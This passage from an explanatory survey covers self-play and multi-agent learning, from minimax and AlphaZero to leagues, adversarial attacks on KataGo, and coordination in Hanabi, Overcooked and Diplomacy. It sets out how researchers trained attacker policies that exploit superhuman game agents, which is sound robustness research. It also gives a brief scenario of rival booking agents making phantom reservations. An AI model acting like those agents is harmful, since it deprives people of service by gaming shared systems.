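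Economists responded to this problem by modelling what people want and what they can do, and working out their behaviour under each policy from that. A simulator of the two gates built this way would contain intruders who prefer not to be caught, so it would predict that always watching gate A catches nobody, which more replay could not reveal. However, the prediction is only as good as the assumptions about people's aims. For example, an intruder who uses gate A because it is the only one a van can get through will keep using it even when it is always watched.

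### Solipsistic training

*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument to AI development as a whole. Developers train systems on fixed collections of text, adjust them against a fixed model of human preferences and test them on fixed benchmarks, none of which changes when the system improves. Trivedi and colleagues call this approach *solipsistic*, a word Littman used in 1994 for treating other agents as part of the environment. In their opening scenario, rival booking systems in San Francisco make phantom restaurant reservations to secure seats for their users. The restaurants' systems respond by overbooking, and hundreds of people cannot get a table although many tables are empty.

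The paper defines *endogenous non-stationarity* as a change in an environment's transition probabilities or rewards that occurs because others adapt to a deployed policy. A change in the weather does not count. The *train-test-deploy gap* is the policy's score on historical data minus its score once others have responded. It has the same form as the sim-to-real gap, but covers only the loss caused by those responses. Trivedi and colleagues expect individuals to change their habits, institutions to rewrite their rules, and other algorithms to retrain in response to the policy.

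The paper's most distinctive claim is that exploiting a regularity destroys it, and that more aggressive exploitation destroys it faster. Formally, a policy is *self-undermining* if the adjustment that most improves its training score lowers its score in deployment. The paper proves that this happens if the pattern depends on others not changing their behavior, the others adapt in their own interest, their adaptation hurts the deployer, and the adaptation is large enough for that harm to outweigh the direct gain. The result depends mostly on the last condition, so the proof shows that the effect is possible but not how common it is.

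In the two-gate example, the replay simulator's error depends on how strongly intruders respond to the guard. Suppose the guard chose gates by coin toss when the log was recorded, and intruders switch away from gate A in proportion to the extra time the guard spends there. The simulator predicts an 80% success rate for always watching A in every row below.

| Intruders, out of 100, who leave A if the guard always watches it | Caught by always watching A | Best share of nights at A | Caught by that policy |
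|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 100% | 80% |
| 10 | 70% | 100% | 70% |
| 50 | 30% | 65% | 54.5% |
| 80 | 0% | 59% | 52.8% |

If 10 in 100 intruders abandon the old pattern, the simulator overestimates the guard's results but still produces the right policy. Using that policy makes it the wrong one only when more than 15 in 100 abandon the pattern. Even then, the guard does best by exploiting the old pattern a little, because some intruders still follow it.

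Others will respond that strongly only if they notice the policy, are able to change, and have a reason to change in a way that hurts the deployer. The spammers in the paper's web spam example meet all three conditions, as do senders of junk mail. Some of the paper's other cases do not meet all three. Price differences between cryptocurrency exchanges often lasted for days, although anyone able to trade on both exchanges could have profited by closing them. Pricing algorithms that learn to keep prices high do adapt to one another, but the firms that use them benefit because customers pay more.

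The paper also counts predictive text as self-undermining, because writers drift towards the phrases it suggests. This drift may well be bad for writing, but it makes the next word easier to predict, so by the paper's own definition it is closer to the opposite of self-undermining. The bank's loan forecast works the same way. In both cases the environment's response strengthens the pattern, and a developer who looked only at prediction error would see nothing wrong.

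Trivedi and colleagues argue that even a very capable system could not predict how the world will respond to it, because a large deployment creates situations with no precedent in the data, people react to being predicted, and there are too many possible joint behaviours to model. They add that people in an open society are entitled to contest decisions that affect them, so even a perfect forecast would not give a system the right to decide for everyone.

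The point about people reacting to predictions is weaker than it looks. The guard who tosses a coin can publish the policy without doing any worse, and the minimax theorem extends this guarantee to a large class of zero-sum games. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a forecaster can influence events and still make forecasts that no efficient test can distinguish from the true outcomes. Trivedi and colleagues also write that regret bounds assume little or no shift between training and deployment, but the √T bound holds without that assumption, and Farina and Perdomo's result depends on its doing so.

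Trivedi and colleagues have a stronger case where interests are mixed, because such games can have several stable outcomes, some much worse than others. Littman, in his retrospective, doubts that such games can be meaningfully solved. Trivedi and colleagues use "cooperation" to mean the process by which a society settles on one of these outcomes, which is neither a predictable-by-design environment nor a common-payoff game. They ran no experiments on whether solipsistic training makes a system worse at this, and they expect such training to keep working in narrow domains. For everything else, they recommend tests in which the other participants adapt to the system under test.

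Adaptation also takes time. The paper notes that developers can update an AI system in days, while organisations and laws take months or years to change. If the intruders need 30 nights to notice that the guard always watches A, the guard catches about 24 of them in that time, compared with 15 for a guard who tosses a coin. If the guard keeps watching A, he catches nobody for the rest of the year and finishes with 24, compared with about 182 for the coin-tosser. Switching to the coin on the thirty-first night would bring his total to about 191, but he would have to know when the intruders had noticed, and he can't learn that from the old log.

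## Self-play against opponents

Chess programs can train entirely in simulation and beat every human player, even though nobody can simulate their future opponents. In some games this doesn't matter, because one policy is safe against every possible opponent.

### The minimax theorem

John von Neumann proved in 1928 that such a policy exists in any two-player zero-sum game with a finite number of strategies. Let x be the odds with which the first player chooses among strategies, y the second player's odds, and u(x, y) the first player's average payoff. The *minimax theorem* states that

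max over x of [min over y of u(x, y)] = min over y of [max over x of u(x, y)] = v.

On the left, the first player commits to x, and the second player picks the most damaging reply. On the right, the second player commits first. Both orders give the same result, v, the *value* of the game, so committing first is not a disadvantage. A first player who uses the best x therefore averages at least v against any opponent, including one who has read the policy and prepared for it. The guard's coin toss at the two gates was a policy of this kind. When both players use such strategies, neither can gain by switching alone, and the pair is a *Nash equilibrium*.

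Suppose two people play rock-paper-scissors, but a win with rock counts for two points and any other win for one. Choosing each move a third of the time is no longer safe, because an opponent who always plays rock gains an average of a third of a point per round. The safe odds are a quarter rock, half paper and a quarter scissors. Against them, rock wins two points a quarter of the time and loses one point half the time, so it breaks even on average, as do paper and scissors. But the safe odds also only break even against an opponent who always plays rock, while a player who knew the opponent would do this could win a point every round with paper.

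Chess players don't need to randomize their moves, because nothing is hidden and they take turns. Either one side can force a win or both can force at least a draw. But no computer can check every line of play to find out how, so programs have to approximate the safe strategy by practising.

### How AlphaZero trains

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) from the rules alone. Its neural network takes a position and produces a probability for each move, along with an estimate of the final result between −1 for a loss and +1 for a win. The network starts with random numbers, and training repeats four steps:

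1. From the current position, the program explores many possible continuations. It favours moves that the network considers likely, moves that have led to good positions, and moves it has rarely tried.
2. It converts the number of times it tried each move into a new set of probabilities and uses them to choose a move. It does this for both sides until the game ends.
3. It scores the game by the rules, as −1, 0 or +1.
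4. It adjusts the network to bring its move probabilities closer to those from the search, and its estimates closer to the actual result. The adjusted network then plays the next games.

If p stands for the network's move probabilities, π for those from the search, w for the network's estimate and z for the actual result, step 4 reduces

(z − w)² − Σ π(a) log p(a),

plus a small penalty on large numbers in the network. The search looks ahead, so its choices are usually better than the network's first guess. Once the network has learned to make those choices without searching, the next search starts from a better guess and can find something better still. The results of finished games keep the estimates tied to the rules.

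AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program, after four hours of training, with 5,000 specialized processors generating games. The fully trained versions then played 100 games each of chess, shogi and Go against strong programs they had not trained against. AlphaZero won 28 and drew 72 against Stockfish, won 90 and lost 8 against the shogi program Elmo, and beat an earlier version of AlphaGo Zero by 60 games to 40.

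### Regret and the average strategy

Poker is harder because each player's cards are hidden from the other. A player who bets only with strong hands reveals them by betting, so a good player must sometimes bluff. How often to bluff depends on how often the opponent folds, and how often the opponent should fold depends on how often the player bluffs.

*Regret matching* handles this by keeping a running total, for each move, of how much more that move would have earned than the player's actual strategy. The player then chooses among the moves with positive totals, with probabilities proportional to those totals (*Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, 2018). The table shows the results when two identical players use this rule in the modified rock-paper-scissors game, each updating its totals against the other's current probabilities.

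| Round | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 2 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 25% | 75% | 0% |
| 4 to 6 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 7 | 0% | 58% | 42% |
| 10 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 13 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Average of rounds 1 to 12 | 23% | 43% | 35% |

The players go from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. A player who stopped training at round 13 and kept that strategy would lose a point every round to an opponent who always played paper. The average of the first twelve rounds is much safer, since no opponent can win more than about 0.27 points a round against it. With more rounds, the average approaches the safe odds of 25%, 50% and 25%.

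The average strategy improves because each player's regret limits what the other can lose. Suppose the first player has averaged c points per round, and neither player's average regret exceeds ε. No fixed strategy could have earned the first player more than c + ε against the opponent's moves. The opponent's average strategy therefore holds the first player to that amount, so the value v can't exceed c + ε. By the same reasoning, no fixed reply could have held the first player's average strategy below c − ε, so that strategy guarantees at least c − ε, which is at least v − 2ε. This argument works only when one player's gain is the other's loss.

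*Counterfactual regret minimization* extends this to poker by keeping separate totals for each situation a player can distinguish by their own cards and the betting so far. It weights each total by the chance that the deal and the opponent's choices would lead there. By the bound in *OpenHoldem* (2020), halving the error takes four times as many rounds, though *Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* reports faster progress in practice. Libratus, which was built with this family of methods, beat champion players at two-player poker in 2017. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), it did so with aggressive "overbets" that top players did not use at the time.

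Other learning rules cycle too. *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (2017) proves that a broad class of them keeps returning close to its starting point in zero-sum games whose equilibrium uses every strategy. *Single Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2019) notes that in most versions of the poker method, the average strategy settles at an equilibrium but the latest one never does. AlphaZero could use its latest network because a winning move in chess still wins when the opponent expects it, unlike a bluff in poker.

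Averaging is hard when each strategy is a large neural network, so newer programs are designed to damp the cycles instead. They change the network less as training goes on and penalize it for moving too far from a reference policy. *GARIP* (2026) used a running average of past policies as the reference, then trained a new opponent to exploit the resulting policy. Policies trained with the penalty were harder to exploit in Connect Four and Othello. In a small piece-dropping game where plain self-play did not cycle, the penalty only weakened play.

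### An opponent of matching strength

Self-play also supplies practice at the right level of difficulty. A player learns little from opponents who are much stronger or much weaker. In self-play the opponent is a copy of the learner, so the two are always about equally good, and the games get harder as the learner improves. Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction*, call such a sequence of increasingly hard games an *autocurriculum*. They imagine a solitary player who surrounds territory with black stones on an empty grid and soon runs out of things to learn, whereas adding an opponent turns the task into the game of Go.

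*Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI, 2017) used self-play to train simulated four-legged "ants" and two-legged humanoids in contests such as sumo wrestling and penalty kicks. For the first 10–15% of training, the agents also earned rewards for basics such as standing and moving forward. After that, the reward depended only on the contest's result. The agents learned to tackle, duck and feint without being rewarded directly for any of these moves.

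Some of the skill carried over to a situation with no opponent. Bansal and colleagues applied a sideways force to a simulated sumo wrestler that had never trained in wind. At the weakest force, it stayed up for an average of 372 steps out of a possible 500, compared with 179 for an agent that had trained alone to walk. At the strongest force, the averages were 123 and 95.

But opponents did not stay evenly matched when each agent practised only against its rival's latest version. One would pull ahead early and the other never recovered. Bansal and colleagues got better results by drawing opponents at random from earlier in training. Among humanoid sumo wrestlers, those trained only against the latest version won 25% of their matches against wrestlers trained in other ways, while those that also met opponents from the more recent half of training won 63%. Ant-shaped wrestlers did best with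 opponents from the whole of training. Long training against one rival also produced policies that failed against unfamiliar opponents, and for humanoids, training a pool of three learners worked better than training one.

Two years later, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, found six successive stages of strategy in a simulated game of hide-and-seek. In one, the hiders learned to build shelters out of movable boxes. The seekers then learned to use ramps to get over the walls. Each strategy in this game led to a new counter-strategy, but in other games players can return to old ones.

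### Cycles and leagues

In the strategy game StarCraft II, a fast attack may beat an opponent who is slowly building an economy, the economy may beat a cautious defence, and the defence may beat the fast attack. A program that learns only to beat the latest version of itself can cycle through these strategies indefinitely, forgetting how to beat each one once its opponent stops using it.

Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues dealt with this in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* by training their program, AlphaStar, in a *league* of current and past opponents. The league had twelve learning agents. Three *main agents*, one for each playable race, were meant to become strong. They trained against themselves and against past players, with more games against the past players that beat them most often. Three *main exploiters* played only the current main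 agents and looked for weaknesses in them. Six *league exploiters* looked for weaknesses shared by the whole league. DeepMind periodically reset the exploiters so that they would find new kinds of attack, and added frozen copies of all twelve agents to the league during training. Over 44 days, the league grew to almost 900 players.

AlphaStar reached Grandmaster level with all three races, ranking above 99.8% of ranked human players. Unlike AlphaZero, which learned from the rules alone, its agents began by imitating human games, because random play would almost never produce the thousands of steps needed to build and use a new kind of army.

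In a smaller experiment, Vinyals and colleagues compared ways of choosing opponents. An agent trained by plain self-play won 46% of its games on average against whichever of its past versions was hardest for it to beat. An agent that divided its training between itself and past opponents won 71%. The plain self-play agent's high overall rating did not reveal how much it had forgotten. In the tests against humans, AlphaStar played under anonymous accounts, so opponents could not study it. Vinyals and colleagues say that these results do not directly measure how well it would resist people who played it repeatedly.

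A league is not always necessary. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) used plain self-play to train an agent for a strategy game in which each player sees only part of the map. After seven days of training on four graphics processors, the agent beat the two strongest human players, one by 189 games to 67 and the other by 32 to 18. It played with a running average of the network's weights over training, which was consistently stronger than the latest network.

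### Opponents that self-play never meets

A policy trained by self-play practises only in positions that its opponents reach. Once both sides play sensibly, they stop reaching positions that only a foolish player would allow, so the policy may never learn to handle those positions. An attacker can then look for foolish moves that work against it.

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) tested policies released by Bansal and colleagues, which had trained against random past versions of their opponents. They froze each policy, the *victim*, and trained a new opponent solely to beat it. Because the victim no longer changed, ordinary reinforcement learning was enough to train the new opponent. This took 20 million time steps, less than 3% of the victim's total.

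In one contest, a humanoid runner tries to get past a blocker. The normal blocker stopped the runner in 47% of attempts. The adversarial blocker stayed on the ground in a contorted position and won 86%, often because the runner fell over without being touched. Gleave and colleagues then replaced the runner's reading of the blocker's position with a fixed value. The runner now won 99% of the time, so the attack had depended on what the runner observed. Strange behavior alone was not enough to beat the runner, since blockers that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of attempts.

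Training the runner further against this attacker cut the attacker's success rate to about 10%. But when Gleave and colleagues trained a new attacker against the retrained runner, it won at least as often as the first had, this time by tripping the runner. In sumo, where a fallen attacker loses at once, one attacker knelt in the middle of the ring. Its victim fell over trying to tackle it in 88% of matches. The method worked less well on ants, which have fewer joints for an opponent to observe.

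These humanoids were clumsy athletes, so perhaps only weak policies have such holes. The Go program KataGo was a much harder test.

### The attacks on KataGo

KataGo trains by self-play, much as AlphaZero does. It was the strongest publicly available Go program when Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked it in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). The attackers could only place stones or pass, like any other player, but while training their own program they could query KataGo's network to find out how it would respond.

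The first attack tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules used for computer Go. The attacker was trained with 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo and won 99.9% of games, but only when KataGo did not search ahead. A hand-written rule about when to pass stopped the attack completely.

The second attack was more serious. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by occupying every free point next to it. The attacker got KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning usually stayed above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The attack won 97% of games when KataGo examined about 4,000 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo plays well beyond human strength. At 10 million positions, which would take more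 than an hour per move on a good home computer, the attack still won 72%. Training the attacker took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo.

The attacker was not a strong Go player. It beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, professionals beat amateurs, and human amateurs beat the attacker. Researchers had argued that such cycles should become rare as players of a game like Go get stronger.

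People could also use the attack. One of Wang's colleagues, an expert Go player, learned it from the game records and, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The expert also won after giving the bot nine extra stones, normally a hopeless handicap. Others beat four other strong Go programs with the same attack. KataGo had been in public use since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before.

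KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its training games, 0.08% at first, from positions with such rings. The original attacker soon won almost no games. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the improved network, and it began winning again with a slightly different ring. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested later versions of this defence and two other defences. The table combines results from both studies with one figure from *Beyond the Board*, the research group's own summary. A *visit* is roughly one position examined in the search.

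| Defence | KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None, 2022 | 4,096 | 97% |
| None, 2022 | 10 million | 72% |
| Practice on rings, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| More practice on rings, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| More practice on rings, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| New attacks added, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Different kind of network | 65,536 | 78% |

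The rows do not measure steady progress or decline, because the attackers differed and some had trained longer than others. One attack not in the table did not use rings. It led the December 2023 network to give away two stones for no reason, and won 91% of games at 512 visits.

For the nine-round defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. The final network lost only a few percent of games to the attackers it had trained against. A new attacker, trained with less than 5% as much computing as the network, won 81% of games when KataGo searched with 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. The defences therefore made attacks harder and increased the computing they required, especially when KataGo searched deeply. They protected KataGo against any one fixed attack with little computing, but not against an attacker that could adapt. To a human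 player, the new rings looked much like the old ones and were no harder to defend against.

KataGo's developer had suggested that the weakness came from its type of network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board and might misjudge large groups. Tseng and colleagues built a Go program around a transformer, a type of network without that restriction, and it lost to rings too. That left self-play as a likely cause. A program that always faces an opponent with its own tendencies has little incentive to explore positions that both players misjudge.

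### What the guarantee needs

This is consistent with the minimax theorem, which shows that a safe Go strategy exists but not that KataGo has found it. Self-play produces a policy that is safe against every opponent only if the game has two players with exactly opposed interests, the simulator has the right rules, and training comes close to equilibrium.

The regret argument fails with three or more players because one player's loss is no longer another particular player's gain, and two players can leave a third worse off, even by accident. It also fails with two players whose interests partly overlap. *Regret Minimization in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (2013) explains that low regret then leads only to a *coarse correlated equilibrium*, in which no player would have gained by using one fixed strategy throughout while the others played as they did. This does not guarantee that any player's average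 strategy is safe. Even so, programs trained this way have done well in poker competitions with more than two players. Common-payoff games raise a different problem, because a policy has to suit its partner.

The rules must also stay the same. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) trained agents by self-play, mostly in small versions of poker, and then let an adversary remove some of their legal moves. In a game with 50 states, removing moves at well-chosen points did 2.2 times as much damage as removing them at random, and in one with 5,531 states it did 4.8 times as much. More training did not help the agents recover.

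The hardest condition to check is how close training has come to equilibrium. The usual measure is *exploitability*, which is how much the best possible opponent wins against a policy beyond the value of the game. A program's score against itself doesn't measure this, since two equal players split their wins however weak they are. In small games a computer can calculate exploitability exactly. In Go, which has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, researchers can only train attackers and use the best one's result as a lower bound. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained attackers against agents in a fighting game. One attacker beat an agent trained with one of the standard methods in more than 90% of matches from either side of the screen. Training in leagues made agents harder to exploit, but human players could still beat them fairly consistently by defending and timing low kicks well.

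A more encouraging result comes from Stratego, a board game in which each player arranges 40 pieces in secret. In *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) trained a program called Ataraxos by self-play for a few thousand dollars, after a much more expensive industrial effort had failed to surpass the best humans. They reduced the cycles by rewarding the program for varying its play, strongly at first and then less. When they lowered this reward too quickly, the program improved fast, then stopped learning and often became easy to exploit.

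Ataraxos played 20 games over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, the most successful Stratego player in history. Sokota and colleagues told Niemeijer that the program would not adapt, gave him time to prepare between games, and paid him extra for each win or draw. Ataraxos won 15 games, drew 4 and lost 1. This was a much better test of whether a program can withstand an opponent who adapts to it than AlphaStar's anonymous matches were. But 20 games against one person may not expose a weakness. KataGo's went undetected through three years of public play until researchers trained a program to look for it.

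## Self-play with partners

A policy trained by self-play can carry over less well when the players share a goal than when they compete. In a two-player zero-sum game, a fully trained policy is safe against any opponent. There is no such guarantee in a common-payoff game, because a policy scores well only if it fits the partner's policy, and in self-play the learner's only partner is a copy of itself.

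### The lever game

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a game for two strangers. Both players see the same ten levers, and each pulls one without knowing the other's choice. If they pull the same lever, they earn its payoff. Otherwise they earn nothing. Nine of the levers pay 1 point and the tenth pays 0.9.

An agent that practises with a copy of itself settles on one of the nine levers. Suppose it pulls lever 3 slightly more often than the others early in training. The two copies then match on lever 3 more often, training reinforces that choice, and soon they always pull it and score 1.0. A second developer's agent goes through the same process and may settle on lever 7. Two agents trained separately match one time in nine, so they score about 0.11 on average.

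The sim-to-real gap is therefore 0.89 points out of a possible 1. The simulator has every rule of the game right but models the partner incorrectly. The total variation distance between a partner who always pulls lever 3 and one who is equally likely to pull any of the nine is 8/9, which is also the size of the loss. More practice in the simulator doesn't reduce this loss, because it only makes the agent more confident in lever 3.

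Only the 0.9 lever stands out, and two agents that both chose it for this reason would score 0.9 every time. Self-play never arrives at it, because an agent playing with its own copy can do better with any other lever. The 0.9 lever is only a good choice if the partner reasons the same way, because an agent that pulls it alongside an ordinary self-play agent scores nothing.

The developers therefore need to agree on a way of training, even if they can't agree on a lever. Hu and colleagues call this problem *zero-shot coordination*. The developers choose a learning rule together but train their agents separately, and the agents must then cooperate without time to learn about one another. Other researchers use the term for any first meeting with an unfamiliar partner, including a person.

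Choosing lever 3 is a convention, like driving on the left. It works if everyone follows it, and another choice would have worked equally well. A simulator that contains only the rules of a game can't teach an AI which convention a future partner will follow.

### Why opponents are easier

Two-player zero-sum games can also have several equilibria, but the result is the same even if the players have learned different ones. In the lever game, it is an equilibrium for both players to pull the same lever, whichever it is, but players who have learned different equilibria earn nothing together.

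A partner's mistakes also do more harm than an opponent's. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) compares two small games. In the competitive game, the AI picks a branch where it expects its opponent to hold it to 3 points, but the opponent makes a mistake and the AI gets 7. In the common-payoff game, the AI picks the branch that leads to 8 points if its partner also chooses well, but the partner makes a mistake and both get 1, the worst result in the game.

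Competing agents keep setting each other new problems, but Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) point out in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* that this stops in a cooperative game. Once two copies of an agent have found an arrangement that works, neither gains by trying another on its own.

### Hanabi

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players build five stacks of cards in order, one for each colour, for at most 25 points. Each player can see everyone's cards except their own. Players use a limited supply of hints to point out a colour or rank in someone's hand, and good teams give these hints extra meanings. Self-play agents do this too, but their meanings are often private. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives the example of hinting "blue" to make a partner play the leftmost card.

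Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents with a leading self-play method, using four network designs and three random starting points per design. The agents averaged 23.97 points when playing with copies of themselves and 2.52 when playing with one another. In one pair, the first agent hinted a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", while the second took the same hint to mean "play your second card".

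*Other-Play* addresses this by randomly renaming interchangeable parts of a game, such as the colours in Hanabi. Each player gets a separate renaming in each training game, so one player's blue might be the other's red, and a private meaning for "blue" is useless. Ordinary self-play maximizes *J*(π₁, π₂), the score of the two players' policies together, while Other-Play maximizes the average of *J*(π₁, φ(π₂)) over all the renamings φ. In the lever game, the renamings shuffle the nine equal levers but leave the odd one alone. Favouring one of the nine therefore scores only 0.11 on average in training, so the agent learns to pull the odd lever.

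Hu and colleagues also tried an extra training task, in which the agent predicted whether its own cards were safe to play or discard.

| Training method | Score with a copy | Score with separately trained agents |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play and Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play and card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| All three | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Agents trained with each method score almost the same when paired with a copy of themselves, so a developer who tested only in self-play would have had no reason to prefer one method over another.

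Twenty members of a board game club then played one game with an agent trained by all three methods and one with a leading self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the first and 9.15 with the second. The self-play agent had averaged 20.99 points with agents that differed from it only in their random starting point. The trial was small and none of the players were experts. Still, doing well with separately trained programs is weak evidence that an agent will do well with people.

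Other-Play needs a programmer to list the game's symmetries, and it removes only conventions that depend on them. One agent trained with Other-Play still used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". According to *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022), agents trained this way tend to hint a card's rank to show that it is playable. The paper also says Other-Play held the previous best zero-shot score in Hanabi.

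### Overcooked

Carroll and colleagues built a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, and their version has since become the standard test of cooperation between people and AI. Two cooks share a small kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it on a plate and deliver it. Each delivery earns both of them 20 points.

For each of five kitchens, Carroll and colleagues recorded about 16 games played by pairs of people. They trained one network to imitate the players in half of the recordings and a second to imitate those in the other half. They then trained an agent to cook with the first network and tested it with the second. Agents trained by self-play did very well with copies of themselves but much worse with the second network. The agent trained with the first network did far better with the second than the self-play agents did.

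The same pattern appeared, less strongly, when 60 people each played all five kitchens with one type of agent. The agent trained with human data scored higher than the self-play agents in three kitchens and about as well as the best of them in the other two. Carroll and colleagues suggest that the difference was smaller because people learned to work around the self-play agents' habits. In a ring-shaped kitchen, those agents usually kept going in one direction, bumping into their human partners until the humans gave way. In another kitchen, they used only the top pot and waited for soup from it while their human partner filled the bottom one.

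Carroll and colleagues also considered another explanation. The models that imitated people behaved more randomly than a trained agent, so practising with them may have helped because it produced more varied situations, whether or not these resembled human play. The researchers thought this unlikely, but suggested testing it by training one agent on many kitchens.

### Diplomacy

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. They all move at once, and a player can order units to support another player's attack. Players therefore have mixed interests and need temporary cooperation to do well. In the "no-press" version, players may not talk, so they have to signal their intentions through their moves.

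In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent called DORA by self-play, without any human games. It was superhuman in a two-player version, where the minimax theorem applies. In the seven-player game, they tested it with agents built from records of human play. A single DORA among six of these human-like agents did poorly, and a single human-like agent among six DORAs did extremely badly. This suggests that the two kinds of agent had learned incompatible ways of playing.

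The next year, many of the same researchers built an agent that stayed closer to human play. In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) argue that in games involving cooperation, self-play alone can't guarantee good results with people, even with infinite computing power. For example, an agent trained from scratch in a game with free conversation would almost certainly not invent English. Starting with a policy that imitated human play and continuing with self-play was not enough either, because the policy drifted away from how people play.

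Their solution was to penalize this drift throughout training. If τ is a policy that imitates people and *u* is the usual payoff, each player maximizes

*u*(π) − λ·*D*(π, τ),

where *D* measures how far the player's policy π is from τ, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose people choose move A 90% of the time and move B 10% of the time, but B is worth 0.1 more. With λ = 0.1, the player chooses B 23% of the time. With λ = 0.01, it chooses B almost always. A move that people never make stays at zero in either case, which makes it hard for the agents to develop a private code. The agent expected the other players to stay close to human habits, but used a weaker penalty for its own moves.

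Two versions of the resulting agent, Diplodocus, played anonymously in a 200-game tournament with 62 people, each facing six of them at a time. They had the highest average scores among players with more than two games. They ranked first and third by Elo rating, which also accounts for opponents' strength.

### Varied partners

Human data is expensive to collect, so other researchers have tried to produce varied partners in simulation. In *fictitious co-play*, they train several agents by self-play from different random starting points and save copies from early, middle and late in training. They then train a new agent to cooperate with all the saved copies. The early copies stand in for unskilled people.

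Agents with different starting points may still end up with similar habits. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) describes a method called CoMeDi, which looks for conventions that work badly with the ones it has already found, then trains an agent on all of them. In the ring-shaped kitchen, people paired with an expert human averaged a score of 3.25, and only CoMeDi's agent scored higher.

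But if all the partners in a pool try to maximize the score, none of them will act like a person who wants something else. In *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023), one kitchen has both onions and tomatoes, but tomato soup takes many extra moves, so every partner in the pool makes onion soup. When a person who dislikes onions starts a tomato soup, the agent spoils it. Adding more partners of the same kind would not help, because none of them would choose tomatoes.

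### Varied kitchens

In *Cross-Environment Cooperation*, Jha and colleagues ran an experiment much like one that Carroll and colleagues had suggested in 2019. An agent trains only with a copy of itself, but in a different kitchen each time, drawn from a generator that can produce about 10¹⁷ layouts. A habit such as "go to the third square from the left" is useless in most of these layouts, so training favours habits that work in many of them, such as keeping out of the partner's way.

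Agents trained in a single kitchen scored zero when tested in 100 new kitchens with unfamiliar AI partners, even if they had trained with varied partners. The cross-environment agents delivered soup. Jha and colleagues then had 80 people each play in one of two kitchens where the rival agents had trained but the cross-environment agents had not. The cross-environment agents scored higher than fictitious co-play but lower than E3T, a self-play method that makes the partner's moves partly random and trains the agent to predict them. But people rated the cross-environment agents as better partners than E3T's, and collided with them least. Jha and colleagues suggest that adapting to people may have lowered the score when the people played badly.

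The result shows that self-play can prepare an agent for unfamiliar partners, but varying the environment doesn't remove every convention. If the levers changed places before each game but both players saw the same arrangement, two copies of an agent could still learn to pull the leftmost 1-point lever. Other-Play prevents this by shuffling the levers separately for each player.

Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, found this weakness in a task that resembles a lever game with two levers. A grid has two goals, and two agents earn reward only if both go to the same one. Agents trained by Cross-Environment Cooperation coped well with new goal positions but did worse with new partners. When both were new, they scored about half as much as agents trained by Cross-Environment Co-Play, the method Zhang and colleagues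 propose.

This method combines the two kinds of variety. It trains several agents by self-play across many kitchens, then trains a new agent with all of them, again across many kitchens. The new agent also learns to predict what will happen next, which requires it to anticipate its partner. In one situation, the agent put its last onion in the nearest pot if its partner was skilled. With a less skilled partner, it used a different pot so that at least one soup would get finished.

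The new agent scored higher than five other methods, including CoMeDi and Cross-Environment Cooperation, in a test with 73 people in two kitchens that were new to it. The test did not include E3T, which had scored highest with people in the earlier study. Zhang and colleagues say that the variety of partners and kitchens limits the method. Its partners all learned by maximizing the soup score, so the tomato problem may well remain.

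### Varied partners with mixed motives

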